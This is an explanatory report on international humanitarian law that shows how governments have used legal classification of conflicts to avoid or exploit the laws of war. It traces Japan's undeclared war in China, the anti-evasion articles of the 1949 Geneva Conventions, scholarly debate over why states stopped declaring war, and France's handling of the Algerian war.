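# How legal classification is used to escape the laws of war, from undeclared wars to cyber operations

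## How the laws of war decide which rules apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting or have stopped taking part. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified. Two Additional Protocols of 1977 add to the Conventions, and customary law fills some of the gaps for states that have not joined a treaty.

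Most of the laws of war apply only when a situation, an act or a target falls into a legal category such as "armed conflict", "attack" or "object". Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs, and its law-enforcement rules allow soldiers and police to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life. A government that finds a rule inconvenient can therefore either break it or describe events so that the rule doesn't apply. Governments were already doing this in the undeclared wars of the 1930s. Similar arguments now concern whether shutting down a computer network is an attack and whether data are objects.

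### Five questions

A military lawyer who wants to know what IHL requires of an operation has to answer roughly these questions:

1. Is there an armed conflict? If there is none, law-enforcement rules govern any killing, and the ordinary courts deal with anyone the soldiers arrest.
2. Which kind of conflict is it? An international armed conflict (IAC) is a conflict between states and brings in the full Geneva Conventions. A non-international armed conflict (NIAC) sets a state against an organised armed group, or such groups against each other, and far fewer treaty rules govern it.
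3. Is the act an attack? Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Most targeting rules cover attacks only.
4. Is the target an object, and is it a military objective? An object loses its protection and becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its loss offers a definite military advantage.
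5. Is the person a civilian? Soldiers may not target civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

If a raid on a bridge during an armed conflict counts as an attack, the commander must do everything feasible to verify that the bridge is a military objective. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, the commander must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The commander must call off the raid if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which states have charged with spreading knowledge of international humanitarian law, lists these duties in a sample memorandum to warring states at the end of its opinion paper *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024). Most of these duties do not apply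 if the operation is not an attack, which is why so much of the dispute over cyber operations is about whether they count as attacks.

Some IHL duties also apply outside armed conflict. Treaty bans on stockpiling certain weapons hold in peacetime, and a prisoner of war remains protected after the fighting ends, until his captors release him and send him home. Human rights law, in turn, continues to apply during war. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice explained that the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life persists in war, but that IHL then determines what counts as arbitrary. The International Law Association's *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010) quotes this passage at length. A killing that would violate the right to life in peacetime can therefore be lawful once an armed conflict has begun.

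The UN Charter prohibits the "use of force" between states, and an "armed attack" gives the victim state a right of self-defence. These terms belong to a separate body of law and do not decide whether IHL applies. The ICRC insists on keeping the two bodies of law separate because IHL exists to protect victims "with no regard to who started the fighting".

### The triggers in Common Articles 2 and 3

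Two articles stand in the same words in all four Conventions, and lawyers call them "common" for that reason.

Common Article 2 sets out when the Conventions apply to conflicts between states. It covers declared war and "any other armed conflict" between two or more states, "even if the state of war is not recognized by one of them", as well as the occupation of territory, even without armed resistance. States no longer declare war as a formal diplomatic act, so, as McLaughlin (2016) points out in *Common Article 2 as a paradigmatically challenging threshold for the application*, whether the article applies depends mainly on the words "armed conflict". The Conventions do not define the term. According to the ICRC, the omission helped to keep politics out of the question, because the drafters had seen the results of relying on declarations and wanted a term that depended on facts. Droege similarly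 notes that a test based on objective facts left the parties less discretion than one based on their own acknowledgement of war.

Common Article 3 applies to "armed conflict not of an international character" on the territory of a state party. Under it, "each Party to the conflict", the armed group as well as the government, must at least give humane treatment to people who take no active part in hostilities. These include fighters who have laid down their arms and those who can no longer fight because of wounds, sickness or detention.

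Article 3 contains no definition either. Following the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Tadić* decision of 1995, most lawyers require that the armed group have some organisation and that the violence reach a certain intensity. The ICRC paper lists indicators for each. Indicators of organisation include a command structure, a headquarters, and the ability to recruit, train and negotiate a ceasefire. Indicators of intensity include the number and length of clashes, the weapons, the casualties and the flight of civilians. No single indicator is decisive. There is no minimum duration, but the ICRC thinks it extremely unlikely that one use of force could start a NIAC by itself.

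### How much force starts a conflict between states

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a conflict between states also needs a minimum level of violence. For example, a patrol might cross a disputed border, exchange fire for ten minutes, and leave behind one soldier, whom the other side captures.

On the ICRC's view, the two states are now in an IAC. Its 1952 commentary, edited by Jean Pictet, says: "It makes no difference how long the conflict lasts, how much slaughter takes place". A minor skirmish is enough, as is force by one side that the other never answers, but the force must be a hostile act. An accident does not start a conflict, nor does an individual who acts outside his authority. A coastguard crew that meets resistance when it boards a foreign fishing boat does not necessarily start one either. This view is attractive because it protects the soldier from the first hour.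 He is a prisoner of war, the ICRC may visit him, and his captors may not put him on trial for shooting at them.

The International Law Association, a learned society whose committee studied conflicts from 1945 to 2010, came to the opposite conclusion. It found "little evidence" that the Conventions apply, even between states, unless fighting reaches some intensity. Armed forces often clash at disputed land and sea borders, and governments do not treat these incidents as armed conflicts unless they grow. Of the episodes the committee found that a court or other authority had called an armed conflict, the least violent was a thirty-hour battle between Argentine forces and armed militants. Under this view, peacetime law applies until the fighting is intense enough, and neither state gains the wartime powers to kill without warning, detain without trial or seize cargo on the high seas before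 then. But the soldier left behind on the wrong side of the border is then not a prisoner of war, and he must rely on human rights law and diplomacy.

The evidence on each side has a weakness. The ICRC cites rulings by the Yugoslavia tribunal, the International Criminal Court and the Special Court for Sierra Leone, but those cases arose from large wars, and none depended on whether ten minutes of shooting amounts to an armed conflict. The International Law Association relies heavily on what governments say about border clashes, which they have reasons to play down. Their silence may reflect what they believe the law to be, but it may equally be a way of avoiding the law, in which case it is poor evidence of where the threshold lies.

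Some writers have looked for a middle position. Opinio Juris' *A Hypothetical About the Beginning of IAC* (2020) describes scholars who accept a threshold but set it extremely low. It also defends the view, which its author admits is an outlier, that human rights law governs the first shot and IHL governs the rest, because the first shot is the event that brings IHL into force. *Some Reflections on the Threshold for International Armed Conflict* (2022) argues that the ICRC's "first shot" approach opens the way to escalation after a minor incident, because it brings in the permissions of war along with the protections. It proposes that the humanitarian rules could apply separately from the rules on hostilities, with the Charter's requirements of necessity and proportionality further restraining targeting. This looks like the best option for a captured soldier, and it would remove much of the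 incentive to mislabel a clash, but it asks states to separate rules that the Conventions present as a whole.

A related dispute is over how to classify force that one state uses against a third party on another state's territory. For example, a government may bomb an armed group's camp across the border without the neighbour's consent, and the neighbour may not shoot back. Lawyers agree that consent would rule out a conflict between the two states, and that an invasion would create one. For the cases in between, RULAC's *Contemporary challenges for classification*, a page of the Geneva Academy's database of armed conflicts, sets out three readings. The fighting may be only a NIAC, because the group is the real opponent. The lack of consent may make the whole conflict an IAC. Or there may be an IAC between the two states alongside a NIAC with the group, as RULAC and the ICRC both hold.

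Gill, in *Letter to the Editor from Professor Terry Gill*, objects that consent belongs to the law on when states may use force and has no bearing on whether hostilities are actually taking place. A reply in Just Security answers that the ICRC has in mind armed interventions that involve violence, so a pilot who crosses a border by mistake does not start a war. Orakhelashvili, in *Confuse the law, protect the aggressor*, thinks the ICRC's concept is too broad because it includes operations in which the two states' forces never meet. If an IAC exists, the full Conventions protect people living near the camp as civilians of an enemy state. Otherwise, they have only the more limited protection of the rules for NIACs.

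### Who classifies

International law has no central authority that classifies a situation as an armed conflict, according to the ICRC's 2024 paper. The parties must work out for themselves which law governs their operations. The test is objective in that a government's opinion does not change the facts, but the government is the first to apply it and often the only one to do so before fighting begins.

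The ICRC classifies situations independently. It usually tells the parties and the public its conclusion, but in exceptional cases it does not disclose it. In 2024 it counted more than 120 armed conflicts involving over sixty states and 120 armed groups. About 100 of them were NIACs, up from fewer than thirty in 2000. Commissions of inquiry and courts also classify conflicts, but generally after the event and only in the cases that reach them.

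Regan (2024), in *International Law and the Humanization of Warfare*, argues that courts should not defer to a state's own description of whether it is in an armed conflict. He disagrees with observers who would apply human rights law to fighting with armed groups unless the state expressly declares that it is in an armed conflict. Their proposal has a humane purpose, since human rights law is stricter about killing, but it would again make a government's declaration decisive, which the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions tried to prevent.

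### One killing under three labels

Soldiers at a roadblock see a man driving towards them with a rifle on the passenger seat. He is not aiming it at anyone. They recognise him and shoot him dead. The table shows how the law treats the shooting in peacetime, in a NIAC where he fights for an organised armed group, and in an IAC where he is a soldier of the enemy state. The last two rows cover the case where the soldiers capture him alive instead.

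| | Peacetime | NIAC: fighter for an armed group | IAC: enemy soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the soldiers shoot him? | Only as a last resort, against an imminent threat to life. On these facts, no. | Yes, without warning, unless he surrenders or is out of the fight. | Yes, without warning, unless he surrenders or is out of the fight. |
| What if a bullet also kills a civilian passenger? | Very hard to justify, since the soldiers had no lawful ground to fire. | Lawful if the soldiers took feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm was not excessive next to the military advantage. | The same test as in a NIAC. |
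| Can the state prosecute him for fighting? | Yes, for any crime under ordinary law. | Yes. National law may punish him merely for taking up arms, even if he obeyed IHL. | No, so long as he obeyed IHL. The state can still try him for war crimes. |
| How must it treat him after capture? | As a criminal suspect, with a court able to review his detention. | Humanely, without torture or cruelty. He is not a prisoner of war. States claim wider powers of security detention, whose limits lawyers dispute. | As a prisoner of war, with registration, letters and ICRC visits, until release after hostilities end. |

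The first row changes most. *The NIAC Threshold* (Opinio Juris, 2016) describes armed conflict as the only situation where killing is lawful as a first resort. Some lawyers would qualify this. The International Law Association reads the ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities as pointing towards a common rule of necessity for all lethal force, which would bring the wartime columns slightly closer to the peacetime one.

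The rules in the NIAC column are the most convenient for a government, because they let it shoot the man as it would a soldier and still try him for murder. RULAC's *Classification of armed conflicts* explains that a soldier's immunity from prosecution, and the prisoner-of-war status that goes with it, exist only in an IAC.

The answers in the table also depend on the soldiers knowing who the man is. Having a rifle on the seat does not make him a fighter. If he is a farmer who keeps a gun to protect himself from thieves, he is a civilian, and killing him on purpose is unlawful under all three headings. If he is a civilian who sometimes joins in the fighting, the soldiers may target him only while he does so. If they are in doubt, they must treat him as a civilian. So even when everyone agrees that a conflict exists, the attacking side can still choose a convenient answer to the fifth question.

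### Classification gaming

Classification gaming means choosing a legal label to avoid a rule or gain a permission, while the effects of the act stay the same.

The practice takes two forms. One is under-classification, which means denying that an armed conflict exists, or that it is of the more regulated kind, in order to avoid the duties that would follow. The American jurist Richard Baxter said at a Brussels symposium in 1974 that the "first line of defence" against IHL is "to deny that it applies at all". The motives are often political. Admitting that there is an armed conflict at home means admitting a loss of control, and governments fear that it will give the rebels some standing. *Counterterrorism and the risk of over-classification of situations of violence*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, gives Russia's position on the Chechen insurgents and Turkey's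 on the Kurdistan Workers' Party as examples.

Denying a NIAC should constrain a government more, because the stricter law-enforcement rules stay in force. A state that follows those rules gains no extra permission to kill. The denial becomes dangerous when the army fights as it would in a war but the government refuses to apply IHL. Denial also removes other protections. IHL binds armed groups, while lawyers still dispute how far human rights law does. IHL also requires the parties to let impartial relief through to civilians, and an act can legally be a war crime only if there is an armed conflict. The loss is clearer between states, because a state that denies an IAC also denies captured soldiers prisoner-of-war status.

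Over-classification means claiming that an armed conflict exists when the facts do not support it, in order to use the wider permission to kill or detain that applies in war. The article on counterterrorism argues that this has become the more common fault since 2001. One of its examples is Egypt, where security forces said they had killed forty alleged terrorists in raids after a bomb hit a tourist bus in Giza in late 2018. The raids seemed intended to kill militants rather than arrest suspects. According to the article, Egypt had apparently never said publicly which body of law it was applying, so the example is clearer evidence of warlike conduct than of a false claim of armed conflict.

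Others besides governments also have an interest in the wider category. An armed group may exaggerate how organised it is to look stronger and attract recruits and money. Prosecutors find war crimes easier to prove than crimes against humanity, and some humanitarian organisations gain a basis for their work once a non-international armed conflict (NIAC) exists.

### Telling gaming from honest disagreement

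Many disputes over classification involve no attempt to evade the law. When several armed groups fight one government and no single group's violence is intense enough for a non-international armed conflict, the ICRC would add the violence together, provided that the groups coordinate. It thinks it unrealistic to expect a state to meet heavy fighting by a coalition with police measures alone. The ICRC's updated 2025 Commentary takes the same position and, as Fortin (2026) notes in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, specifies that a shared ideology does not prove coordination. The article on counterterrorism opposes this kind of flexibility because each loosening of the test exposes more people to wartime killing and detention. Both sides have published their reasons, and neither has written its rule to suit one operation. A government that adopts either view in advance and accepts its consequences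 is not using classification to escape the law.

No treaty or court provides a test for distinguishing such disagreement from evasion. This report proposes the following three signs as a working test. Each sign is evidence of evasion but can mislead.

The most telling sign that a government is using classification to escape the law is that it claims a category's permissions but refuses its duties. IHL's permission to kill an enemy fighter comes with obligations towards him once he is wounded or captured. A government refuses those obligations when it shoots men as fighters and then maintains that Common Article 3 does not cover them. An army that mistreats prisoners while its government accepts that the rules bind it is possibly doing something worse, but it is breaking the law rather than using classification to escape it.

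A government may also use different labels in different forums, for instance by pleading law enforcement before a human rights court and war before its own parliament. These differences need to be checked against the forum, because the same words can have different legal meanings. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an "internal armed conflict" in EU asylum law need not meet IHL's definition, so an asylum official and a defence ministry can describe the same country differently and both be right. Opponents of a government's policy may switch labels too. Goodman recounts how opponents of United States policy towards al-Qaeda called the situation an armed conflict when that label would have triggered fair-trial protections, and denied that it was one when the label would have allowed prolonged detention.

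The last sign is a label applied after the act. If soldiers were acting under a legal category, their orders or the legal advice behind them ought to reflect it. Such advice can stay secret for years, so its absence from the public record proves little at first. A NIAC also develops over weeks of fighting, so a government may apply the label in good faith some time after the first clashes. The suspicion is stronger when the government first uses the label after someone questions the soldiers' legal right to fire, and their orders were based on a different body of law.

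## Undeclared wars and the Geneva Conventions of 1949

Before 1949, the treaties that limited how states fought applied to "war", and many lawyers treated war as a legal status that a government could choose whether to enter. On this view, two armies could be fighting each other while their governments maintained that they were not at war. The first Geneva Convention, of 1864, and its revisions dealt only with war between states, according to the ICRC commentary *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016).

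States usually entered a state of war by declaring it. According to lagen.nu's *Convention (III) relative to the Opening of Hostilities* (1907), Russia and Japan went to war without a declaration in 1904, which set off a movement for written rules. That movement led to Hague Convention III of 1907. In the U.S. State Department's text, Article 1 forbade states to open hostilities "without previous and explicit warning", either a reasoned declaration or an ultimatum. Article 2 required them to notify neutral states without delay, though a telegram was enough. The Convention set no penalty for skipping the warning and left unclear which law governed fighting that neither side called war.

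The label "war" mattered most at sea and in trade. A state at war could stop and search neutral merchant ships, seize cargo that would help the enemy, and blockade the enemy's coast against all shipping. Neutral governments could not let either side march troops across their territory, and any restrictions they placed on arms exports had to apply to both sides. A government that declared war therefore gained rights against foreign shipping but risked losing foreign suppliers.

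After the First World War, states had more reason to avoid calling a conflict a war. The Covenant of the League of Nations did not forbid war outright; it only made members wait three months before starting one, as O'Mahoney (2024) points out in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*. But under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant was treated as having committed an act of war against every other member, and the others had to impose economic sanctions on it. In the Pact of Paris of 1928, states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Neither treaty defined "war", so a government could send an army into a neighbouring country and claim that it had broken neither. Other governments that did not want to impose sanctions had little reason to contradict it.

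### Japan and China avoid the word

In 1894 Japan and China declared war on each other in the ordinary way. Japan won, and in the 1895 Treaty of Shimonoseki China ceded Taiwan and other territory and agreed to pay 200 million taels of silver. Russia, Germany and France objected to one of the cessions because it threatened Russian and German expansion in northern China. O'Mahoney notes that they did not dispute a victor's right to impose terms.

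In September 1931, officers of the Japanese army unit that guarded a railway in Manchuria blew up a stretch of track, blamed Chinese troops, and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region. Japan told the League of Nations that it was defending its railway and its nationals. Japan belonged to the League and had signed the Pact of Paris, so admitting to a war would have meant admitting a breach of the Pact and perhaps inviting sanctions.

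China did not declare war either. Its army was weaker than Japan's, its government was also fighting Communist forces at home, and it hoped the League would act if China appeared to be the victim of aggression. A declaration would have weakened its appeal to the League and given Japan the right to stop foreign ships bound for Chinese ports.

The League's commission of inquiry reported in 1932 that Japan had seized a large area of Chinese territory without declaring war. The American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, told both countries that the United States would not recognise any "situation, treaty or agreement" brought about in breach of the Pact, and the League's Assembly adopted nearly the same words. Japan and China signed an armistice that year but no peace treaty that redistributed rights. O'Mahoney takes the contrast with 1895 as a sign that other states no longer accepted victory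 as a source of rights. *Diplomacy and Peacemaking under the Shadow of the Illegitimacy of War* (2026), a conference paper based on primary sources, also finds that the justifications for the two invasions differed radically.

Full-scale fighting between Japan and China broke out near Beijing in July 1937 and spread to Shanghai and Nanjing, yet neither government declared war for more than four years. Japan called the fighting the "China Incident". Both governments avoided a declaration in large part because of an American statute, the Neutrality Act of 1937. Once the President found that a state of war existed, the Act barred Americans from selling arms or lending money to either side. Japan bought much of its oil and scrap metal in the United States and feared for its wider trade there. China made few heavy weapons and needed foreign arms and credit even more. President Roosevelt thought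 the Act would hurt China more than Japan, and he never made the finding.

Japanese officials considered declaring war in late 1937, partly because a declaration would have let the navy stop neutral ships. Without one, the blockade of the Chinese coast covered only Chinese vessels. China did not declare war until December 1941, when the United States had entered the war and there was no American neutrality left to preserve.

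Japan called its war in China an "incident" largely for reasons of trade, but its army also used the word against prisoners. In August 1937 the Army Ministry told its forces in China that, because Japan was not engaged in full-scale war, it was not appropriate to follow every provision of the treaties on land warfare. General Akira Mutō, a former head of the army's Military Affairs Bureau, later told Allied interrogators that the question of captured Chinese soldiers had been "quite a problem". In 1938 the army decided that, because the conflict was officially an "incident", the captives would not count as prisoners of war. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal relied on Mutō's account in its judgment.

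Evidence of classification gaming is rarely this direct. Japanese officials cited the label as their reason for refusing a protection, while their soldiers fought and took captives as in any war. But the label does not explain all of the army's conduct. Japanese troops killed prisoners in 1937 and did so again after 1941, in wars that Japan had declared.

### From "war" to "armed conflict"

The ICRC quotes a passage explaining why the drafters of 1949 did not rely on the word "war" alone. A state could always claim that it was "merely engaging in a police action" or defending itself, and the term "armed conflict" made such arguments "less easy". A government can still dispute the facts, but it can no longer argue that the Conventions do not apply because no war was declared.

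The wording of Common Article 2 leaves a gap. The Conventions apply even if "one of" the parties does not recognise a state of war, but the article does not mention wars that neither party recognises, such as the one between China and Japan in 1937. The ICRC argued in its commentaries of the 1950s that two governments cannot tacitly agree to keep the Conventions from applying, because the Conventions exist to protect individuals. Lawyers now generally accept this, though it rests more on the treaty's purpose than on its wording.

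Article 2 also binds the states that have joined the 1949 Conventions towards each other, even if other states in the war have not joined. The Hague rules of 1907 applied only if every state in the war had joined the treaty, so one ally that had not joined could release all the others from their duties. The Geneva Conventions of 1929 had already dropped that condition.

Civil war was harder to deal with, because until shortly before 1949 most lawyers thought that a treaty of this kind could not govern a conflict inside a state. An early ICRC draft nevertheless applied the Conventions to internal conflicts and listed civil wars and colonial conflicts as examples. A Red Cross conference in Stockholm removed the examples in 1948, and in Geneva many governments refused to accept the full Conventions for fighting against rebels. They settled on Common Article 3. *Article 3 common to the four Geneva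 Conventions of 1949* reports that delegates were already calling it a "Convention in miniature". Under its last sentence, applying the article does not affect the legal status of the parties. This was meant to remove an excuse for denying that a conflict existed, since a government could treat captured rebels humanely without recognising their movement.

Colonial governments had a particular interest in the outcome because they would be the first to decide whether an uprising amounted to an armed conflict. Examining Common Article 3 and the rules on occupation, Burra (2026) argues in *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* that a divide between European and non-European peoples shaped key features of the Conventions. The drafting history at least partly supports this argument, since the drafters dropped the reference to colonial conflicts and left the threshold for armed conflict undefined.

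### The articles against evasion

Governments in the Second World War had also taken protection away from people after capturing them, so a better threshold was not enough. When Italy left the Axis in September 1943, Germany seized several hundred thousand Italian soldiers, called them "military internees" instead of prisoners of war, and put them to forced labour without letting the ICRC visit them. The Vichy government agreed to let Germany convert French prisoners of war into civilian workers, and those who accepted lost the protection of the 1929 Convention.

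Several articles of the 1949 Conventions block moves of this kind. Article 6 of the first three Conventions and Article 7 of the Fourth forbid special agreements between states that worsen the position of people the Conventions protect, so a defeated government can no longer sign away its soldiers' rights.

The next article in each Convention forbids protected people to renounce their rights, even in part. The drafters doubted that a prisoner's consent could be free, and an absolute bar means nobody has to prove coercion. But the bar can work against prisoners' wishes. During the Korean War, tens of thousands of Chinese and North Korean prisoners told their captors they did not want to go home, some of them under pressure from fellow prisoners. China and North Korea insisted that the Third Convention required the return of every prisoner. The United Nations Command refused to send them back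 by force, and the dispute held up the armistice for more than a year.

Article 5 of the Third Convention requires a captor who doubts whether a captured fighter qualifies as a prisoner of war to treat him as one until a "competent tribunal" has decided. The captor therefore cannot withhold protection by leaving the question unanswered. But the duty begins only if "any doubt" arises, and the article does not specify whose doubt counts or what kind of tribunal is competent. A government may therefore claim that it owes no hearing because it has no doubt.

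Article 47 of the Fourth Convention bars an occupier from depriving the people in occupied territory of the Convention's benefits by changing the territory's institutions, making an agreement with the local authorities, or annexing the land. The drafters had recent examples of each. Japan had set up Manchukuo, a nominally independent state, in occupied Manchuria. Germany had made agreements with the authorities of countries it occupied, and it had annexed western Poland.

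A government might also try to withdraw from the Conventions. Each one allows this, normally with a year's notice. But if the state is in a conflict when it gives notice, the withdrawal has no effect until peace has been concluded and the people protected by the Convention have gone home. The ICRC notes that the earlier Conventions were stricter, because a withdrawal had no effect during a conflict even if the state had given notice before the fighting started.

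The withdrawal articles also repeat an older safeguard, the Martens clause. Delegates to the first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, could not agree on whether civilians who took up arms against an occupier were lawful fighters. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, got round the deadlock with a paragraph in the treaty's preamble. In cases the treaty did not cover, civilians and soldiers would still be protected by principles drawn from established usage, "the laws of humanity" and the requirements of the public conscience.

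The clause counters the argument that a government may do whatever the treaties do not expressly forbid. It is less useful in a particular dispute, because it contains no definite instruction for a commander, and lawyers disagree over whether it creates duties of its own or only guides how other rules are interpreted. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

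The drafters left more open than the definition of "armed conflict". Article 5 of the Fourth Convention lets a state withhold some rights from a civilian whom it definitely suspects of activities hostile to its security. The 1949 Conventions also deal mainly with people in enemy hands and contain few rules on bombardment. States did not define "attack" and "military objective", terms that now matter for cyber operations, until 1977.

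### Do governments still avoid the word to avoid the law?

Governments have declared hardly any of the many wars they have fought since 1949. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argued in *Security Studies* in 2012 that the laws of war are the cause. The Monkey Cage's *Why States No Longer Declare War* (2013) quotes her claim that the growth of international humanitarian law created "disincentives to comply with the long-held norm of declaring war". Each new treaty adds duties, and many add ways to prosecute soldiers and leaders. On her account, a government that declares war publicly admits that all of this applies, so governments prefer to leave it unclear whether it does.

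Her book *Wars of Law* (2018) also offers an explanation of why the rules became so demanding. *The Human Condition and the Laws of War* (Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2018) reports that many of the drafters in the late nineteenth century were current or former soldiers, but that by 1949 nearly all were civilians. Armies then had to comply with rules that others had written. Jo (2019), reviewing *Wars of Law*, finds the argument persuasive but asks whether the lives the rules save might outweigh the evasion they provoke.

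Fazal's evidence comes from a dataset that records whether each interstate war began with a formal declaration and whether it ended with a formal peace treaty. An early version covered 1816 to 2000. Until the late 1940s, states formally declared about half of all interstate wars, and seven in ten ended with a peace treaty, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation. O'Mahoney gives the book's figures by period. The share of wars with a declaration fell from about 65 percent in the nineteenth century to 9 percent after 1945, with none declared after 1972. The share that ended in a peace treaty fell from more than 70 percent before 1950 to 15 percent afterwards.

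A decline over time could have many causes. Fazal (2013), in *The Demise of Peace Treaties in Interstate War*, offers a better test by comparing states. She finds that peace treaties become less likely as the number of laws-of-war treaties grows, whether she counts all such treaties or only those that bind a particular state. She argues that leaders avoid admitting to a state of war because the admission could expose them and their soldiers to punishment. The comparison between states supports her explanation, but states were joining these treaties while conquest was losing acceptance, which could also explain the pattern.

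Fazal's Iraq example is weaker, because the United States had already accepted in 2003 that the Geneva Conventions applied to its invasion. In Global Observatory's *Where Have All the Peace Treaties Gone?*, she argues that a peace treaty with Iraq would have been a clear admission that IHL governed American conduct there, including the failure to protect the National Museum from looting. Given its position in 2003, the United States would have conceded little new by signing one.

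Irajpanah and Schultz (2021), in *Off the Menu*, argue instead that the prohibition of war after 1945 changed the meaning of a declaration. Once routine, it came to look like a sign of extreme aims, which made it harder to control escalation and recruit allies. The United Nations also offered governments better ways to justify force. Dunlap (2016), a retired American general, similarly thinks the UN system largely removed the need for individual states to declare war.

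Irajpanah and Schultz count the declarations of war again, examine claims of self-defence and study several undeclared wars. They object that Fazal's coding treats some domestic declarations of emergency as declarations of war. Excluding these, they find none since 1945. They also find that 47 percent of the participants in wars after 1945 sought authorisation from the Security Council, notified it under Article 51 of the UN Charter that they were acting in self-defence, or did both. This counts against the evasion argument, because a government that reports its own use of force to the Security Council is not hiding the facts that make the Geneva Conventions apply.

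The lack of a declaration has not protected leaders from prosecution either. O'Mahoney points out that the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, although Russia had not declared war on Ukraine. He also notes that Iran and Iraq ended their war by accepting a Security Council resolution that urged compliance with the Third Geneva Convention. Governments trying to avoid any admission that the laws of war applied would have had reason to reject that resolution.

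O'Mahoney is closer to Irajpanah and Schultz, who argue that a war is easy to recognise under another name, but he thinks they dismiss relabelling too quickly. He replies that foreign governments also judge whether force is justified, and a state that claims self-defence or decolonisation may win support that it would not get if it declared a conquest. India's seizure of Goa from Portugal in 1961, for example, gained wide acceptance as decolonisation. On O'Mahoney's account, governments do choose labels for their consequences, but usually to escape the ban on war rather than IHL.

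Domestic politics matters too, at least in the United States. Fay (2018) reports in *Why America Won't Declare War* that Congress last declared war in June 1942, and that the country has since used armed force abroad 243 times by the Congressional Research Service's count. Members of Congress avoid voting on declarations of war because they do not want to be on record opposing a popular war or backing an unpopular one. Fazal herself writes in Political Violence at a Glance's *The US Won't Declare War on ISIS* that states also avoid declaring war on armed groups because a declaration would give those groups legitimacy and status.

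Declarations are a poor guide to who fought. In *Codebook for War Declaration Militarized Interstate Incidents (MIIs)*, Gibler and Miller (2023) list all known declarations from 1816 to 2014 and find that most were political statements made without active fighting. In the older dispute data they reviewed, the most common case was a state declaring war on an Axis power so it could attend the conference that founded the United Nations. Fazal counts wars, so these declarations should not inflate her totals much. But they show that governments had political reasons to declare war that were unrelated to the laws of war, and some of those reasons disappeared after 1945.

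The timing makes it hard to choose between the explanations. The UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions are four years apart, and both came just before declarations disappeared. Fazal's figures suggest that the decline started earlier. If states declared 65 percent of wars in the nineteenth century but only about half over the whole period to the late 1940s, they must have declared fewer than half of those fought after 1900. The Charter cannot explain that part of the decline. But the Hague treaties, the League Covenant and the Pact of Paris all date from 1899 to 1928, so the earlier decline fits either explanation, growing regulation of warfare or growing hostility to war itself.

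The evasion argument also has a legal problem. In 1937 Japan could plausibly claim that some treaties did not apply without a "war", but since 1949 a government has gained no exemption from the Geneva Conventions by failing to declare one. At most, it can hope that vagueness will help it with courts, allies or its own public. Some governments may well reason this way, but counts of declarations cannot show it, because a government that fears prosecution and one that fears looking like an aggressor will both avoid declaring war. Internal records like those of the Japanese army could distinguish the two motives. For the period after 1949, such records would need to show how officials argued about whether an armed conflict existed and of which kind, since a government's duties now depend on those questions.

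## International or internal conflict, 1949 to 2007

After 1949 a government could no longer avoid its duties by not declaring war, but it could still deny that an armed conflict existed or call the conflict internal. Bohrer, Dill and Duffy (2020), in *Divisions over Distinctions in Wartime International Law*, find such denials as early as the 1950s. They quote the American government lawyer George Aldrich, who complained in 1973 that states too often "refuse to apply the conventions in situations where they clearly should be applied".

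### What the internal label is worth

A government that calls a conflict internal avoids the law of occupation and the grave-breaches regime, as well as prisoner-of-war status for captured enemies.

Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an army occupies territory once it has actually established its authority there. The ICRC divides this test into three necessary conditions. Foreign forces must be present without the consent of the government in place when they invaded. Their presence must leave that government substantially unable to exercise its powers, and they must be in a position to govern in its place. An occupier must keep public order and make sure the population has food, and it may not move its own civilians into the territory. A government that retakes a rebel province of its own country is not an occupier and has none of these obligations.

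Grave breaches are the most serious crimes under the Geneva Conventions, including wilful killing and torture of people the Conventions protect. Every state must search for suspects, wherever the crime took place, and either try them or hand them over to a state that will. Common Article 3 contains no such duty. The Fourth Convention also defines protected civilians as people in the hands of a state "of which they are not nationals", so it rarely protects citizens from their own government.

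Customary law has since narrowed the difference. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council set up in 1993, took an important step in its *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). The case concerned Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslims and Croats. The appeal judges held that customary rules protect civilians from deliberate and indiscriminate attack in internal wars too, and that individuals can commit war crimes in them. They reasoned that a weapon too inhumane to use against a foreign enemy cannot be acceptable against a state's own people. But they added that only some of the rules for international wars had come to apply to internal wars, and those in substance rather than in every detail.

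In 2005 the ICRC published a study that listed 161 customary rules and found that most of them apply in both international and non-international conflicts. Some governments, including the United States, disputed its methods. Criminal law has also come to treat the two kinds of conflict more alike. The statute of the International Criminal Court originally criminalized starving civilians as a method of warfare only in international conflicts. The court's member states added the crime for non-international conflicts in 2019, but the change binds only states that accept it.

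By 2007, whether a conflict was classified as international or internal mattered more for what happened to the people an army captured than for how it could bomb a town, because customary law had not extended combatant status to rebels.

### Algeria, 1954 to 1962

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its uprising against French rule in November 1954. Algeria was legally part of France, and French governments called the fighting "events" and the army's role in it "operations to maintain order". By the end of 1956 France had about 400,000 soldiers there. They used aircraft and artillery, shot people on sight in forbidden zones, and moved about two million villagers into camps.

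French courts tried captured FLN fighters as criminals. France carried out the first executions by guillotine in June 1956 and had executed about two hundred people by the end of the war. In 1958 the FLN announced that it had killed three captured French soldiers in reprisal.

The army itself found the label inconvenient. In March 1958 the commander in Algeria, General Raoul Salan, ordered separate camps for fighters captured while carrying arms openly. Officers were to treat them much like prisoners of war and not routinely send them for trial. The order did not give them prisoner-of-war status, so they had no right to the better treatment and the army could withdraw it.

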